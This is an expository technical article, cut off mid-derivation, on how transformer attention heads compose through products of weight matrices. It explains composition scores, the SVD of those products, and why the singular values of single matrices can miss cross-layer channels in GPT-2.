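# Virtual weights and cross-layer composition: what the singular values of single weight matrices miss in transformers

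## How transformer layers are linked by products of weight matrices

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind GPT-2 and nearly all current large language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs a score for every possible next token. What the network has learned is stored in its weights, which are matrices of numbers that stay fixed once training ends. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what procedure the network carries out by studying these weights and the vectors that pass through them.

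Researchers commonly use the singular value decomposition (SVD) to rank the directions that a matrix amplifies, mostly applying it to one matrix at a time. But a layer's output has an effect only if a later layer uses it, which depends on both layers' weights. Multiplying the two layers' weight matrices combines them into one matrix.

### The residual stream

At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, this vector has 768 entries. It starts as a vector for the token plus a vector for its position, and every later component adds something to it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the stream at position $i$, as a given layer receives it, as an exact sum:

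$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i)$$

Here $\Delta_c(i)$ is the output of component $c$ at that position, and the sum is over all components before the layer. The components are attention heads, which move information between positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately using neurons with a nonlinear activation function.

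Most later work has kept the vocabulary of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream computes nothing itself. Each component takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its output back through another, so an earlier component is a writer and a later one a reader. Because the stream is a sum, the reader's input splits exactly into one contribution per writer, however many layers lie between them. A writer's contribution stays in the stream until a later component adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

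The individual entries of the 768-dimensional residual stream have no meaning on their own, because if we rotated the stream and made matching rotations to every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave identically. The useful objects to study are therefore directions and subspaces. Two heads that use different subspaces can share the stream without affecting each other.

### An attention head as two matrices

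A head chooses which positions to look at and then moves something from there to the current position. It has four weight matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, shrink a stream vector of length $d$ to a query, a key and a value of length $d_{\text{head}}$; the fourth, $W_O$, expands the result back to length $d$. In GPT-2 small $d$ is 768 and $d_{\text{head}}$ is 64. With vectors as columns, the score for position $i$ attending to position $j$ is

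$$\ell_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

A softmax function turns the scores for position $i$ into positive attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, and the head adds to the stream at $i$ the vector

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

The QK matrix determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV matrix determines what information it moves from them. Both matrices are $d$ by $d$ (768 by 768 in GPT-2 small), but their rank is at most 64 because each is a product of two matrices that share the head's 64 internal dimensions.

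The products are far larger than their factors, so running a model with them would be inefficient, but they are useful for analysis. Inserting an invertible 64 by 64 matrix and its inverse between $W_O$ and $W_V$ leaves the model's behaviour the same but can change the singular values of $W_O$ and $W_V$. Unlike the spectrum of $W_{OV}$, the spectrum of $W_V$ alone therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates inside the head.

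### Virtual weights and the three compositions

Suppose one component adds $W_{\text{out}}\,a$ to the residual stream, where $a$ is its internal vector, and a later component applies its input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ to the stream. The result includes the term $W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}\,a$. Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}$ a virtual weight. It acts as a direct connection between the two components, although the model does not store it. $W_{\text{in}}$ is on the left because it is applied second. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) writes these products in the opposite order because it follows a software library that stores vectors as rows.

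A head has three input matrices, so an earlier component can affect it in three ways. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) lists the products for an earlier head as $W_Q W_O$, $W_K W_O$ and $W_V W_O$. For pairs of heads, researchers more often multiply the full QK and OV matrices, partly because a key direction that no query matches cannot change where the head attends. The product with $W_K$ counts such a direction in full, while the product with $W_{QK}$ gives it no weight.

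The products come straight out of the attention score. Take a writer head $w$ and a reader head $r$ in a later layer, and split the stream at each position into the writer's output and everything else, called $b_i$:

$$x_i = b_i + W_{OV}^{w} u_i.$$

The vector $u_i$ is the attention-weighted average of what the writer read when it wrote to position $i$. Substituting this for both $x_i$ and $x_j$ in the reader's score gives four terms, as Wang shows:

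$$\ell_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \left[\, b_i^\top W_{QK}^{r}\, b_j + b_i^\top \left(W_{QK}^{r} W_{OV}^{w}\right) u_j + b_j^\top \left(W_{QK}^{r\top} W_{OV}^{w}\right) u_i + u_i^\top W_{OV}^{w\top} W_{QK}^{r} W_{OV}^{w}\, u_j \,\right]$$

The first term does not involve the writer. In the second, the writer's output is at position $j$, which the reader may attend to, and enters through the keys. This is K-composition, with the matrix $W_{QK} W_{OV}$. In the third, the output is at position $i$, which the reader attends from, and enters through the queries. This is Q-composition, with the matrix $W_{QK}^\top W_{OV}$, which differs only in the transpose. The last term has the writer's output on both sides. Wang proves that its size, suitably normalised, cannot exceed that of either one-sided product, and across all 9,504 eligible head pairs in GPT-2 small it was never more than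 0.35 times the smaller one. Wang therefore does not score it as a separate channel.

V-composition concerns what the reader moves once it has decided where to look. Putting the writer's output into the formula for the reader's own output, and writing out $u_j$, gives

$$\sum_{j,k} A^{r}_{ij} A^{w}_{jk} \left(W_{OV}^{r} W_{OV}^{w}\right) x_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the stream as the writer read it. This has the form of a single head, with attention pattern $A^r A^w$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^r W_{OV}^w$, and Elhage and colleagues accordingly speak of a virtual attention head. Q- and K-composition allow no such merger, because their effect goes through the reader's softmax.

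This assumes that nothing changes the stream between the write and the read. In GPT-2, as in most transformers, the model applies layer normalisation before the read. It subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and rescales each entry by a learned factor. The subtraction and the learned factors are the same for every input, so one can fold them into the reader's matrix beforehand. The division depends on the input, so virtual weights hold only up to a scaling factor that varies from position to position. That factor is the same for every writer into a given reader, so it cannot change which writer ranks first for that reader, but it makes comparing long paths through different sets of layers risky.

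### Singular values and the composition score

The SVD writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each piece, a singular component, has an input direction $v_k$, an output direction $u_k$ and a gain $\sigma_k$, the singular value. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The usual order puts the largest gain first, as component 0. A small example:

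$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $M$ sends $(1,1)$ to $(4,0)$, stretching it by a factor of about 2.83. It sends $(1,-1)$ to $(0,2)$, stretching it by a factor of about 1.41. Because the two inputs are perpendicular and so are the two outputs, these factors are the singular values of $M$, and the two matrices on the right are its components.

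A head's OV matrix in GPT-2 small has at most 64 nonzero singular values. Single-matrix spectral analysis takes the components with the largest ones and tries to read a function off their directions. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) has a typical case. Its authors had found heads that were mainly active on code or on non-English text. They decomposed the OV matrix of each and multiplied the top output directions by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final stream into token scores. The heads most active on non-English text turned out to promote tokens from several languages and to avoid English ones. This agrees with when the heads are active, and it is a fair example of what the method can do. (The unembedding is itself a reader of the stream, so even here a second matrix supplies part of the meaning.)

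Ranking the components of the toy matrix $M$ by singular value ignores which output coordinates a later layer reads. If that layer reads only the second coordinate, component 0 contributes nothing to it, and everything it receives from $M$ comes through the weaker component. The singular values would still be 2.83 and 1.41 if the layer read only the first coordinate.

To put a number on how much a reader $R$ picks up from a writer $W$, Elhage and colleagues introduced what later papers call the composition score:

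$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, which equals the sum of squared singular values. With $M$ as the writer, a reader of the first coordinate scores 0.89 and a reader of the second scores 0.45. The score is 0 when the reader's directions are all perpendicular to the writer's. It reaches 1 only if both matrices have rank one and their directions coincide, so pairs of real heads score well below 1. Wang calls the score a coupling coefficient and also applies it to neurons and embeddings. Wang proves that when the two subspaces are randomly oriented, the squared score averages exactly $1/d$. In GPT-2 small, that corresponds to a score of about 0.036, so a score that looks tiny may still be well above chance.

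The score is computed from the weights alone, so it measures a channel that the weights permit. Finding out whether the model sends information along that channel on any text requires running it.

### Two circuits whose wiring is known

To judge whether composed matrices reveal real mechanisms, one needs mechanisms that other evidence has already established. Two serve most often.

An induction head continues a pattern that has occurred before. If the text contains "The cat sat" and later "The cat", the head attends to "sat" and raises its score as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and it must make that token more likely as the next one. Because the tokens are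 random, the model can't predict them by remembering which words tend to go together.

In the standard version of the mechanism, this takes two heads in different layers. The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "sat" also carries information about "cat". The induction head's query at the second "cat" matches this information in the key at "sat", and its OV matrix copies "sat" forward. This link between the two heads is called K-composition. The induction head's attention pattern alone shows where the head attends, but not how it finds that position.

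The other circuit handles indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, and traced most of the behaviour to 26 of its 144 attention heads. They sorted these heads into seven classes, three of which form the core of the algorithm. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first, and write a signal that the name has occurred before and where. Inhibition heads at the end of the sentence read that signal and write into the queries of the name-mover heads, making them attend less to "John". The name-mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

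Merullo and colleagues draw one example of each composition from these two circuits:

| Composition | Product, reader on the left | What the writer changes in the reader | Known example |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | $W_{QK} W_{OV}$ | what a position offers for matching | previous-token head to induction head |
| Q | $W_{QK}^\top W_{OV}$ | what the head looks for | inhibition head to name-mover head |
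| V | $W_{OV} W_{OV}$ | what the head moves | duplicate-token head to inhibition head |

Wang, Variengien and colleagues found the IOI links by running the model and swapping activations between prompts, without using composition scores. Their circuit can therefore be used to check the results of methods that analyze only weights. Can analyzing composed matrices reveal such mechanisms when the spectra of the individual matrices do not?

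## What a matrix product contains that its factors do not

For one writer and one reader, linear algebra gives part of the answer. Write the SVDs of the reader's matrix $R$ and the writer's matrix $W$ as

$$R = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad W = A S B^\top.$$

The writer takes its input along the columns of $B$ and writes to the residual stream along the columns of $A$, with its gains $s_\ell$ on the diagonal of $S$. The reader takes its input from the stream along the columns of $V$, with gains $\sigma_k$ on the diagonal of $\Sigma$, and produces its output along the columns of $U$. Multiplying the two matrices gives

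$$RW = U\,(\Sigma\,\Theta\,S)\,B^\top, \qquad \Theta = V^\top A.$$

The entry of $\Theta$ in row $k$ and column $\ell$ is the dot product of the reader's $k$-th input direction and the writer's $\ell$-th output direction. Both are unit vectors, so the entry equals the cosine of the angle $\theta_{k\ell}$ between them. For two heads of GPT-2 small, $\Theta$ is a 64 by 64 matrix.

The SVD of $W$ gives $S$ and $A$, and the SVD of $R$ gives $\Sigma$ and $V$. Neither SVD alone gives $\Theta$, which compares directions from both. Computing $\Theta$ from the two decompositions takes one multiplication, but it means analysing the matrices together.

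The singular values of $\Theta$ are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspace the writer writes to and the subspace the reader reads from (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*). A principal angle of 0° means that the two subspaces share a direction. If all the angles are 90°, nothing the writer adds reaches the reader. The angles depend only on directions, but the product also depends on the gains, because $\Sigma$ multiplies the rows of $\Theta$ and $S$ multiplies its columns.

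### The composition score as a weighted average

The composition score reduces this table to one number. Because $U$ and $B$ have orthonormal columns, they do not affect the Frobenius norm, so $\lVert RW\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $\Sigma\Theta S$, which are $\sigma_k^2 s_\ell^2\cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$. Dividing by the squared norms of $R$ and $W$ gives the formula that Wang proves:

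$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}, \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_{k'}\sigma_{k'}^2}, \quad q_\ell = \frac{s_\ell^2}{\sum_{\ell'} s_{\ell'}^2}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared weight in its $k$-th component, and $q_\ell$ is the same share for the writer's $\ell$-th component. Both sets of shares sum to one, so $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines. $C^2$ does not depend on $U$ or $B$, so the score measures how strongly two components connect, but not what the writer must receive or what changes in the reader as a result.

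The formula also explains why good connections can have low scores. Suppose two heads use exactly the same 64-dimensional subspace and each has 64 equal singular values. The reader then receives everything the writer writes, yet $C^2$ is only 1/64 and $C$ is 0.125. In Wang's more extreme example, both matrices are the identity on the whole stream, and $C^2 = 1/d$, exactly the average for randomly oriented matrices. Wang intends this result, because the score is meant to detect selective alignment and the identity treats all directions equally. However, a score at chance level therefore does not show that two components fail to communicate.

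The chance level itself takes only a few lines to derive. Keep the singular values of both matrices fixed and apply a random rotation to the writer's output directions. Each of them is then equally likely to point anywhere in the $d$-dimensional stream. The squared cosines between a unit vector and $d$ perpendicular axes always sum to one, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. Every squared entry of $\Theta$ therefore has mean $1/d$, and so does any weighted average of them:

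$$\mathbb{E}[C^2] = \frac{1}{d}.$$

The singular values do affect how widely $C^2$ scatters around this mean. In terms of the shares, Wang's formula for the variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2-\frac1d\Big)\Big(\sum_\ell q_\ell^2-\frac1d\Big).$$

The scatter is widest when both matrices have rank one, in which case $C$ is the absolute cosine between two directions. Even then, large values are very rare in a wide stream. Wang calculates that among 623 million random pairs of directions in 768 dimensions, the expected number with an absolute cosine above 0.2 is about 14, and the expected number above 0.23 is only 0.07. To check the head-level formula, Wang scored a randomly initialised network of GPT-2's shape and found that 2% of head pairs scored more than two standard deviations above chance and 2% scored more than two below.

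Elhage and colleagues had used a simpler baseline, subtracting the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. The singular vectors of these matrices also point in random directions, so the mean of $C^2$ is the same under both baselines, but the spread differs because random matrices lack the uneven singular values of trained ones.

### An example in four dimensions

Let the stream have four dimensions, with perpendicular unit vectors $e_1,\dots,e_4$, and take

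$$W = 10\,e_1b_1^\top + 1\,e_2b_2^\top, \qquad R = 5\,u_1e_2^\top + 1\,u_2e_3^\top.$$

The writer's component 0 has gain 10 and writes along $e_1$. Its component 1 has gain 1 and writes along $e_2$. The reader responds to $e_2$ and $e_3$, and not at all to $e_1$. The only direction in common is $e_2$, so $\Theta$ has a single nonzero entry:

$$\Sigma\,\Theta\,S = \begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad RW = 5\,u_1b_2^\top.$$

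Component 0 holds 99% of the writer's squared weight and contributes nothing to the product. Everything the reader receives comes through component 1.

As with the toy matrix $M$, the writer's component with the largest singular value contributes nothing to the product with this reader. Knowing the reader's singular values as well would not help. If the writer's two output directions were swapped, giving $W = 10\,e_2b_1^\top + 1\,e_1b_2^\top$, both matrices would keep the same singular values, but the product would become $50\,u_1b_1^\top$, which is ten times larger and has a different input direction. If the writer's output directions were $e_1$ and $e_4$ instead, the product would be zero.

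The composition score of the whole pair misses the connection too:

| Writer scored against $R$ | $C^2$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| whole matrix $W$ | 0.0095 | 0.098 |
| component 0 alone | 0 | 0 |
| component 1 alone | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| average for random orientation | 0.25 | |

The whole-matrix score is about one standard deviation below chance, which would lead nobody to investigate this pair. Component 1 on its own scores close to the maximum. The two results are consistent because the squared score of a whole writer is the average of its components' squared scores, weighted by their shares $q_\ell$:

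$$C^2(R,W) = \sum_\ell q_\ell\, C^2(R,W_\ell),$$

where $W_\ell$ is the writer's $\ell$-th component. Component 1 has a share of 1/101, so its 0.96 shrinks to 0.0095. In general a component can add at most its own share to the squared score. In GPT-2 small, a component with less than 1/768 of a head's squared weight always adds less than the chance level, however well a later head reads it.

Yamagiwa and colleagues make a similar objection to the composition score. It gives most weight to directions with large singular values, whereas they want to measure the overlap of whole subspaces. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the gains, but that would not help in this example. With equal gains, $C^2$ would be 0.25, equal to the chance level, because two random planes in four dimensions overlap by the same amount on average.

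Scoring components one at a time works here because the channel coincides with one of the writer's components, which is not always the case. Suppose a writer has two equal gains, $W = e_1b_1^\top + e_2b_2^\top$, and the reader responds only to the diagonal direction $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$. Each component then has a squared score of 0.5, and neither is the channel. The SVD of the product gives the channel as a single component with input direction $(b_1+b_2)/\sqrt2$. When two of a writer's singular values are nearly equal, small changes to the weights can rotate its singular vectors into one another, so decomposing the product is safer.

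None of this shows that trained models contain such pairs, but Merullo and colleagues found one in GPT-2 small. A seemingly weak part of one head's output in the IOI circuit controls what another head in the circuit attends to.

### Computing the SVD of a product

A product of two head matrices in GPT-2 small has a rank of at most 64, so there is no need to decompose it at full size. Take the K-composition product and write out its factors:

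$$W_{QK}^{r}W_{OV}^{w} = W_Q^{r\top}\,X\,W_V^{w}, \qquad X = W_K^{r}W_O^{w}.$$

The matrix $X$ is only 64 by 64. The outer factors are long and thin, and a QR factorisation splits each into a matrix with orthonormal columns and a small triangular one: $W_Q^{r\top} = Q_1T_1$ and $W_V^{w\top} = Q_2T_2$. Then

$$W_{QK}^{r}W_{OV}^{w} = Q_1\,\big(T_1XT_2^\top\big)\,Q_2^\top.$$

The bracket is 64 by 64. If its SVD is $FDG^\top$, the full product has the diagonal entries of $D$ as its singular values, the columns of $Q_2G$ as its input directions and the columns of $Q_1F$ as its output directions. The input directions describe the information the writer must pick up. Since a QK matrix compares two positions, the output directions describe what the stream must contain at the attending position for that information to affect the score. Q-composition swaps the reader's $W_Q$ and $W_K$. For V-composition,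 the reader's $W_O$ replaces $W_Q^\top$ and its $W_V$ replaces $W_K$.

The composition score needs no SVD at all. Wang computes its numerator from small matrices as

$$\lVert W_{QK}^{r}W_{OV}^{w}\rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(X^\top g_Q\,X\,g_V\big), \qquad g_Q = W_Q^rW_Q^{r\top}, \quad g_V = W_V^wW_V^{w\top}.$$

This cuts the arithmetic for each pair by a factor of $(d/d_{\text{head}})^2$, which is 144 in GPT-2 small and 1,024 in the openly available Pythia-6.9B. Pythia-6.9B's full-size head matrices would fill 137 GB of memory. Using the small matrices instead, Wang computed every head-to-head score in the model in 14 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

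Shortcuts of this kind move a factor from one end of a product to the other, which preserves the product's trace and nonzero eigenvalues but not its singular values. For instance, if $M = e_1e_1^\top$ and $N = e_2e_1^\top$, then $MN$ is zero while $NM$ equals $N$, although all the eigenvalues of both products are zero. Elhage and colleagues' software mistakenly treated the Frobenius norm as unchanged by such a move, so for K-composition it measured a matrix such as $W_K^rW_O^wW_V^wW_Q^{r\top}$ instead of the intended one. The mistake affected one diagram, which showed less composition than the model has. Wang's formula avoids this error because it moves factors only inside a trace.

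### Which numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates

Changing coordinates inside a head leaves $W_{OV}$ unchanged but can change the singular values of $W_V$. If $W_V$ has full rank, some choice of coordinates makes all 64 of them equal one. The singular values of $W_V$ alone are therefore weak evidence about what a head does. The short products that Tan and colleagues list, such as $W_KW_O$, have the same defect, since their singular values depend on the internal coordinates of both heads. The singular values of products of full QK and OV matrices do not depend on these coordinates.

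Yamagiwa and colleagues raise a related objection to the composition score. For any invertible $d$ by $d$ matrix $P$, the product $RW$ equals $(RP^{-1})(PW)$, but the new factors generally have different norms, so the score changes while the product stays the same. In the four-dimensional example, let $P$ divide the $e_1$ coordinate by 10 and leave the others unchanged. The reader does not use $e_1$, so its matrix stays the same. The writer's gains become 1 and 1, and $C$ rises from 0.098 to 0.69.

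How much this matters depends on which changes of coordinates preserve the model's behaviour. A $P$ that stretches one axis of the stream generally changes it, because layer normalisation then divides by a different standard deviation. Rotations within the space that remains after subtracting the mean preserve both the behaviour and $C$. This answers much, but not all, of the objection for heads compared across the stream. Yamagiwa and colleagues also found that scores shift substantially with the usual preprocessing of weights, which rewrites the same model in a form that is easier to analyse. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if the weights were prepared in the same way in both.

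### When separate spectra would be enough

If $\Theta$ were the identity matrix, the product would be $U\Sigma SB^\top$. Each component of the writer would feed only the reader component with the same index, and their gains would multiply. The two separate lists of gains would then determine the product's gains. Training produces this arrangement in one well-studied kind of network.

A deep linear network is a stack of weight matrices with no activation functions between them and no residual stream. Let $W_k$ and $W_{k+1}$ be neighbours in the stack. The loss, the number that training reduces, depends on them only through $W_{k+1}W_k$. Call its gradient with respect to that product $Z$. The gradients with respect to the two matrices are then $ZW_k^\top$ for $W_{k+1}$ and $W_{k+1}^\top Z$ for $W_k$, and these satisfy

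$$W_{k+1}^\top\,\big(ZW_k^\top\big) = \big(W_{k+1}^\top Z\big)\,W_k^\top.$$

Under gradient flow, the idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, it follows that $W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}$ and $W_kW_k^\top$ change at the same rate, so their difference never changes:

$$W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1} - W_kW_k^\top = \text{constant}.$$

Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, credit this law to earlier work by Arora and colleagues and by Du and colleagues. If the difference is zero at initialisation, which is called a balanced initialisation, it stays zero throughout training. Then $V\Sigma^2V^\top = AS^2A^\top$, so the two layers have the same singular values and the input directions of one match the output directions of the other. $\Theta$ is therefore the identity, up to signs and ties.

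In such networks, a singular component is one link in a chain that runs through every layer. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe and colleagues worked out how these chains grow. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), this line of work shows that the network approximates the SVD of the input-output correlation matrix one component after another.

Ji and Telgarsky show that alignment can emerge even when the initial weights are unbalanced. They study linear networks with a single output, trained to separate two linearly separable classes. Under gradient flow the weights grow without limit, which makes any initial imbalance negligible. Each matrix, divided by its norm, approaches rank one, and the absolute cosine between one layer's main output direction and the next layer's main input direction approaches 1. Ji and Telgarsky remark that the layers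 do not "waste norm" on components that vanish in the product. In the four-dimensional example, such components hold 99% of the writer's squared weight. Ji and Telgarsky also report a preliminary experiment in which a form of the alignment appeared in AlexNet, a nonlinear image classifier.

Part of this carries over to transformers. Without biases or rotary position embeddings, the loss depends on a head's $W_O$ and $W_V$ only through $W_{OV}$, and on its $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through $W_{QK}$, so the same derivation applies inside a head. In a balanced head, the singular values of $W_V$ are the square roots of those of $W_{OV}$. In that case, training has removed much of the arbitrariness in the head's coordinates. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) studies such conservation laws for modern architectures. One of its theorems implies that weight decay shrinks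 any initial imbalance towards zero.

Between two components that meet only in the residual stream, the derivation fails. Consider two linear blocks, each of which adds its output to the stream:

$$y = (I + FR)(I + WG)\,x.$$

The first block reads with $G$ and writes with $W$. The second reads with $R$ and writes with $F$. Let $Z$ now be the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole map from $x$ to $y$. The two quantities that had to be equal are

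$$R^\top\frac{\partial L}{\partial R} = R^\top F^\top Z + R^\top F^\top ZG^\top W^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}W^\top = ZG^\top W^\top + R^\top F^\top ZG^\top W^\top.$$

They share the last term, which comes from the route through both blocks, but their remaining terms differ. One exists because the reader also receives stream content that this writer did not write, and the other because the writer's output also reaches the end of the network without passing through this reader. A real transformer has many more of these routes, since all later layers can read every head's output.

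Marcotte and colleagues prove a stronger result for residual convolutional networks, an architecture for images. No conservation law links consecutive linear layers in adjacent residual blocks. They prove this only for convolutional networks, but the reason above applies equally to heads.

Even the law inside a head may not hold in practice. Marcotte and colleagues show that ordinary stochastic gradient descent approximately preserves such laws, with an error that scales with the square of the step size. But developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately. For a simplified version of Adam, Marcotte and colleagues checked two-layer linear networks and attention layers numerically and found no conserved quantity, except in a linear network whose two matrices are single numbers. Training may still align particular heads across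 the stream, and evidently does in induction circuits. But no known law guarantees this alignment, so one has to compute $\Theta$ for each pair.

### What the product leaves out

The matrix $RW$ describes an exact linear path between two components, but a transformer places several other operations around that path, including layer normalisation. The fixed part of layer normalisation can be folded into the reader's matrix $R$. Its learned scale factors are generally unequal, so folding can change both the singular values and the input directions. One should therefore use the folded matrix rather than the stored $R$ when computing the SVD, both for single matrices and for products.

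The division by the standard deviation, which cannot be folded into the weights, also has an effect that no virtual weight represents. The divisor depends on the whole stream vector, including directions the reader does not read. In the example, if the writer receives $b_1+b_2$, it writes $10\,e_1+e_2$. If the stream holds nothing else, and leaving aside the subtraction of the mean, this vector is about ten times longer than $e_2$ alone. Normalisation then cuts what the reader receives along $e_2$ to about a tenth. The writer's component 0 therefore weakens the signal from component 1, even though component 0 does not appear in $RW$. A single head has less influence on the divisor when the rest of the stream is large, as it usually is deep in a model.

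Rotary position embeddings complicate the QK matrix. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the stream at the start, but the Pythia models and many newer ones rotate each query and key by angles that depend on its position. Only the difference between the two positions survives in the attention score, which becomes

$$\ell_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top\,\Omega_{i-j}\,W_K\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

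where $\Omega_{i-j}$ is a rotation of the head's internal space. A head therefore has a different QK matrix for every distance between positions. In the simplest case the query and the key each use one direction in a plane that the model rotates. If these directions coincide at distance zero, the rotation multiplies the score by the cosine of its angle. At 90° the connection disappears, and at 180° it changes sign, so a head that strongly attends to some signal when it is near may avoid the same signal when it is further away. Wang's composition scores for the Pythia models use $W_Q^\top W_K$ without the rotation, which is the QK matrix for distance zero. V-composition does not involve queries or keys, so its matrix stays the same at all distances.

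The softmax then depends only on the differences between scores, so a Q-composition term that raises a head's score equally for every position it could attend to has no effect, however large its singular value. The effect of a change also depends on the existing scores. If a head can attend to two positions with equal scores, adding 3 to one score raises that position's attention weight from 0.5 to 0.95. If that position's score is already 10 higher, the same addition raises its weight only from 0.99995 to 0.999998. Elhage and colleagues warn that this saturation can also mislead methods that trace influence with gradients: an induction head that attends almost entirely to one token has almost no gradient through its key, even though the key caused it to attend there.

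The last omission concerns what the writer actually receives. An SVD ranks input directions by how much the matrix amplifies a vector of length one, as if every direction occurred equally often and equally strongly. Real inputs are far from uniform. Let $\Gamma = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ be the second-moment matrix of the writer's inputs $z$ (their covariance matrix if their mean is zero). The average squared size of what passes through both matrices is

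$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert RWz\rVert^2 = \lVert RW\,\Gamma^{1/2}\rVert_F^2,$$

so to rank channels by how much they carry on real text, one should decompose $RW\,\Gamma^{1/2}$ instead of $RW$.

The order can change. Extend the reader in the example so that it also responds faintly to $e_1$, with a gain of 0.1:

$$R = 5\,u_1e_2^\top + 1\,u_2e_3^\top + 0.1\,u_3e_1^\top, \qquad RW = 5\,u_1b_2^\top + 1\,u_3b_1^\top.$$

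On the weights alone, $b_2$ is the product's leading input direction, with a singular value five times that of $b_1$. Suppose the writer's inputs have mean zero and are uncorrelated along $b_1$ and $b_2$, with a standard deviation of 10 along $b_1$ and 1 along $b_2$. The reweighted singular values are then 10 for $b_1$ and 5 for $b_2$, so $b_1$ now leads. If the inputs along $b_1$ and $b_2$ were correlated, the leading output direction would be a mixture of $u_1$ and $u_3$. If the inputs had no component along $b_2$, the channel with the largest singular value in the weights would carry no signal.

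Estimating $\Gamma$ requires running the model on text, and avoiding that is the main attraction of working from weights alone. The result also depends on which text is used. A head's input at each step is an average over the positions it attends to, so the same product can have different leading directions in two kinds of document if the head attends to names in one and to brackets in the other.

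## What singular vectors of single matrices recover

Decomposing one matrix at a time requires no partner matrix or text, and it recovers a good deal in GPT-2. The simplest method uses the unembedding to list the tokens each output direction promotes. *Information Flow Routes* applied this method to OV matrices, and it also works on the output matrices of MLP layers.

In the later layers of GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, most of the leading components give lists of tokens with a recognisable theme, while random matrices give none. One head in layer 22 has a component for fire. In a prompt where "fire" is the expected next word, deleting this component from the head's weights lowers the word's probability more than deleting the head's other components does. Deleting a single component rarely changes the model's overall behaviour, apparently because other heads and MLP layers do similar work.

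A coherent list of tokens is weak evidence about function, since an SVD of a table of word counts by document also yields dimensions with recognisable themes. In the early layers of GPT-2 medium, few components give coherent lists, and QK matrices do poorly in all layers. One would expect this if those components mainly feed parts of the model other than the unembedding, although early layers may simply use categories that people don't recognise.

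The component with the largest gain is often the least informative. In GPT-2 medium, it usually corresponds to very common or very rare tokens. Davis Brown reports the same pattern in VGG-16, an image classifier, where the top singular direction tended to encode something like a fur or hair texture that many classes share.

### Near-ties and the limit on the number of directions

The individual singular vectors are only meaningful if their singular values are far enough apart. Suppose two components have the same gain $\sigma$. Their sum is $\sigma(u_1v_1^\top + u_2v_2^\top)$, and for any angle $\theta$ one can define

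$$u_1' = \cos\theta\,u_1 + \sin\theta\,u_2, \qquad u_2' = -\sin\theta\,u_1 + \cos\theta\,u_2,$$

with $v_1'$ and $v_2'$ defined in the same way. Then $u_1'v_1'^\top + u_2'v_2'^\top$ equals $u_1v_1^\top + u_2v_2^\top$, so the rotated pairs are an equally valid SVD of the same matrix. Only the plane that the two vectors span is well defined.

With a small gap $\delta$ between the gains the SVD is unique again, but fragile. Add a small perturbation $\varepsilon$ that mixes the two components. In the coordinates of the original singular vectors the matrix becomes

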